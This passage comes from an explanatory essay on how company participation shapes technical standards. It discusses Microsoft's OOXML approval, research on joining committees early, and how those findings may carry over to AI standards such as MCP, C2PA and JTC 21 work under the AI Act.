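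The late arrivals affected the count, but approval also required Microsoft's supporters to win over countries that had voted no. Ecma changed the text in response to comments, while both sides kept lobbying, so the figures can't show how many countries switched because of the improvements and how many because of pressure.

The win let Microsoft tell governments that its format was an international standard too, which helped keep Office eligible for contracts that required one. The financial value of the win is hard to estimate, because most offices already used Microsoft's software and might have kept it anyway. Even after approval, the British government chose OpenDocument in 2014 for sharing editable documents, although Britain's national standards body had voted for Microsoft's format.

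The campaign also delayed other people's work. Many countries that had recently joined the subcommittee on document formats did not vote on its later drafts, and some ballots stalled for lack of votes. The current rule that demotes members who miss votes limits such delays only after they have begun.

### Does it help to join early?

Most of these studies measure how much a company took part, not when it joined. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli came closer to measuring the effect of timing when they surveyed American and European companies about standards at ISO and IEC for *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They argued that a company needs both early information about a proposal and a national body that can represent its interests effectively.

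European countries typically had one central standards body with close links to the international ones, while the United States had many competing organisations and weaker coordination. American companies therefore tended to hear about proposals later than European companies and had less influence, despite their technical strength.

This fits the advantage that the formal procedure gives whoever writes the first draft. But Büthe and Mattli relied on companies' own judgments of their influence, and a company that pays for a large standards department may overestimate what it achieves. Such a company would also tend to hear about proposals sooner, so selection also affects the evidence on early entry.

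The mobile phone studies give mixed support for joining a committee early. Leiponen's results suggest that it helps to build relationships, which takes time, before trying to change a specification. Qualcomm, by contrast, benefited from inventing early without taking an active part in the committee. Kang and Bekkers measured when companies applied for patents, so their results show the value of well-timed patent applications before a meeting but provide little evidence about joining a committee in its first year.

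The Microsoft vote shows that late arrivals can affect the result when the decision is yes or no. They have much less chance to decide what goes into the text.

### Which findings apply to AI standards

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have counted the people on AI committees and collected their accounts of the work. None seems to have measured how much participation changed an AI standard, so the older studies are still the best guide to the size of that effect.

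The patent findings apply least to AI standards. Bekkers and colleagues expected their results to hold wherever companies declare essential patents under similar licensing rules, but the best-known AI standards give companies few opportunities to do this. EN 18286 mostly describes policies, records and procedures, and the members writing C2PA's specification mostly can't charge for patents. The findings could become relevant if a future standard required a patented way of authorising an AI agent's payments.

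The findings on attention probably apply where many people submit proposals and few people read them. An unknown developer who proposes a change to MCP may have trouble getting a busy maintainer to look at it, as unknown authors did at the IETF. In JTC 21, experts working on a requested standard have to deal with the draft no matter who wrote it, so the author's name may matter less. Names could still affect which of several hundred comments the experts discuss carefully.

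Start-ups that build agents might benefit from meetings much as the networking start-ups did, because potential customers and buyers also attend. A company that sells hiring software has less to gain from meeting other suppliers, although it could learn early what the standards will require.

The calculation about taking part changes when a standard has legal effect. Microsoft needed only the votes of national bodies, but a standard for the AI Act also needs the European Commission to cite it.

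Second, companies that don't take part can also benefit. If an expert persuades a working group to drop an expensive test, every provider that follows the standard saves money. A study comparing the profits of participants and absent companies might find no difference, even though the expert changed the rules for the whole industry. With an essential patent, by contrast, only the owner collects the fees.

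To measure this kind of influence, researchers would have to track changes to a standard's text rather than companies' profits. They could do this for MCP, whose proposals and discussions are largely public. MCP's maintainers could also deliberately reproduce what happened by accident at the IETF by hiding the proposers' names on a random half of new proposals during the first review. Nobody outside JTC 21 can do comparable work on its standards while the comments stay confidential.
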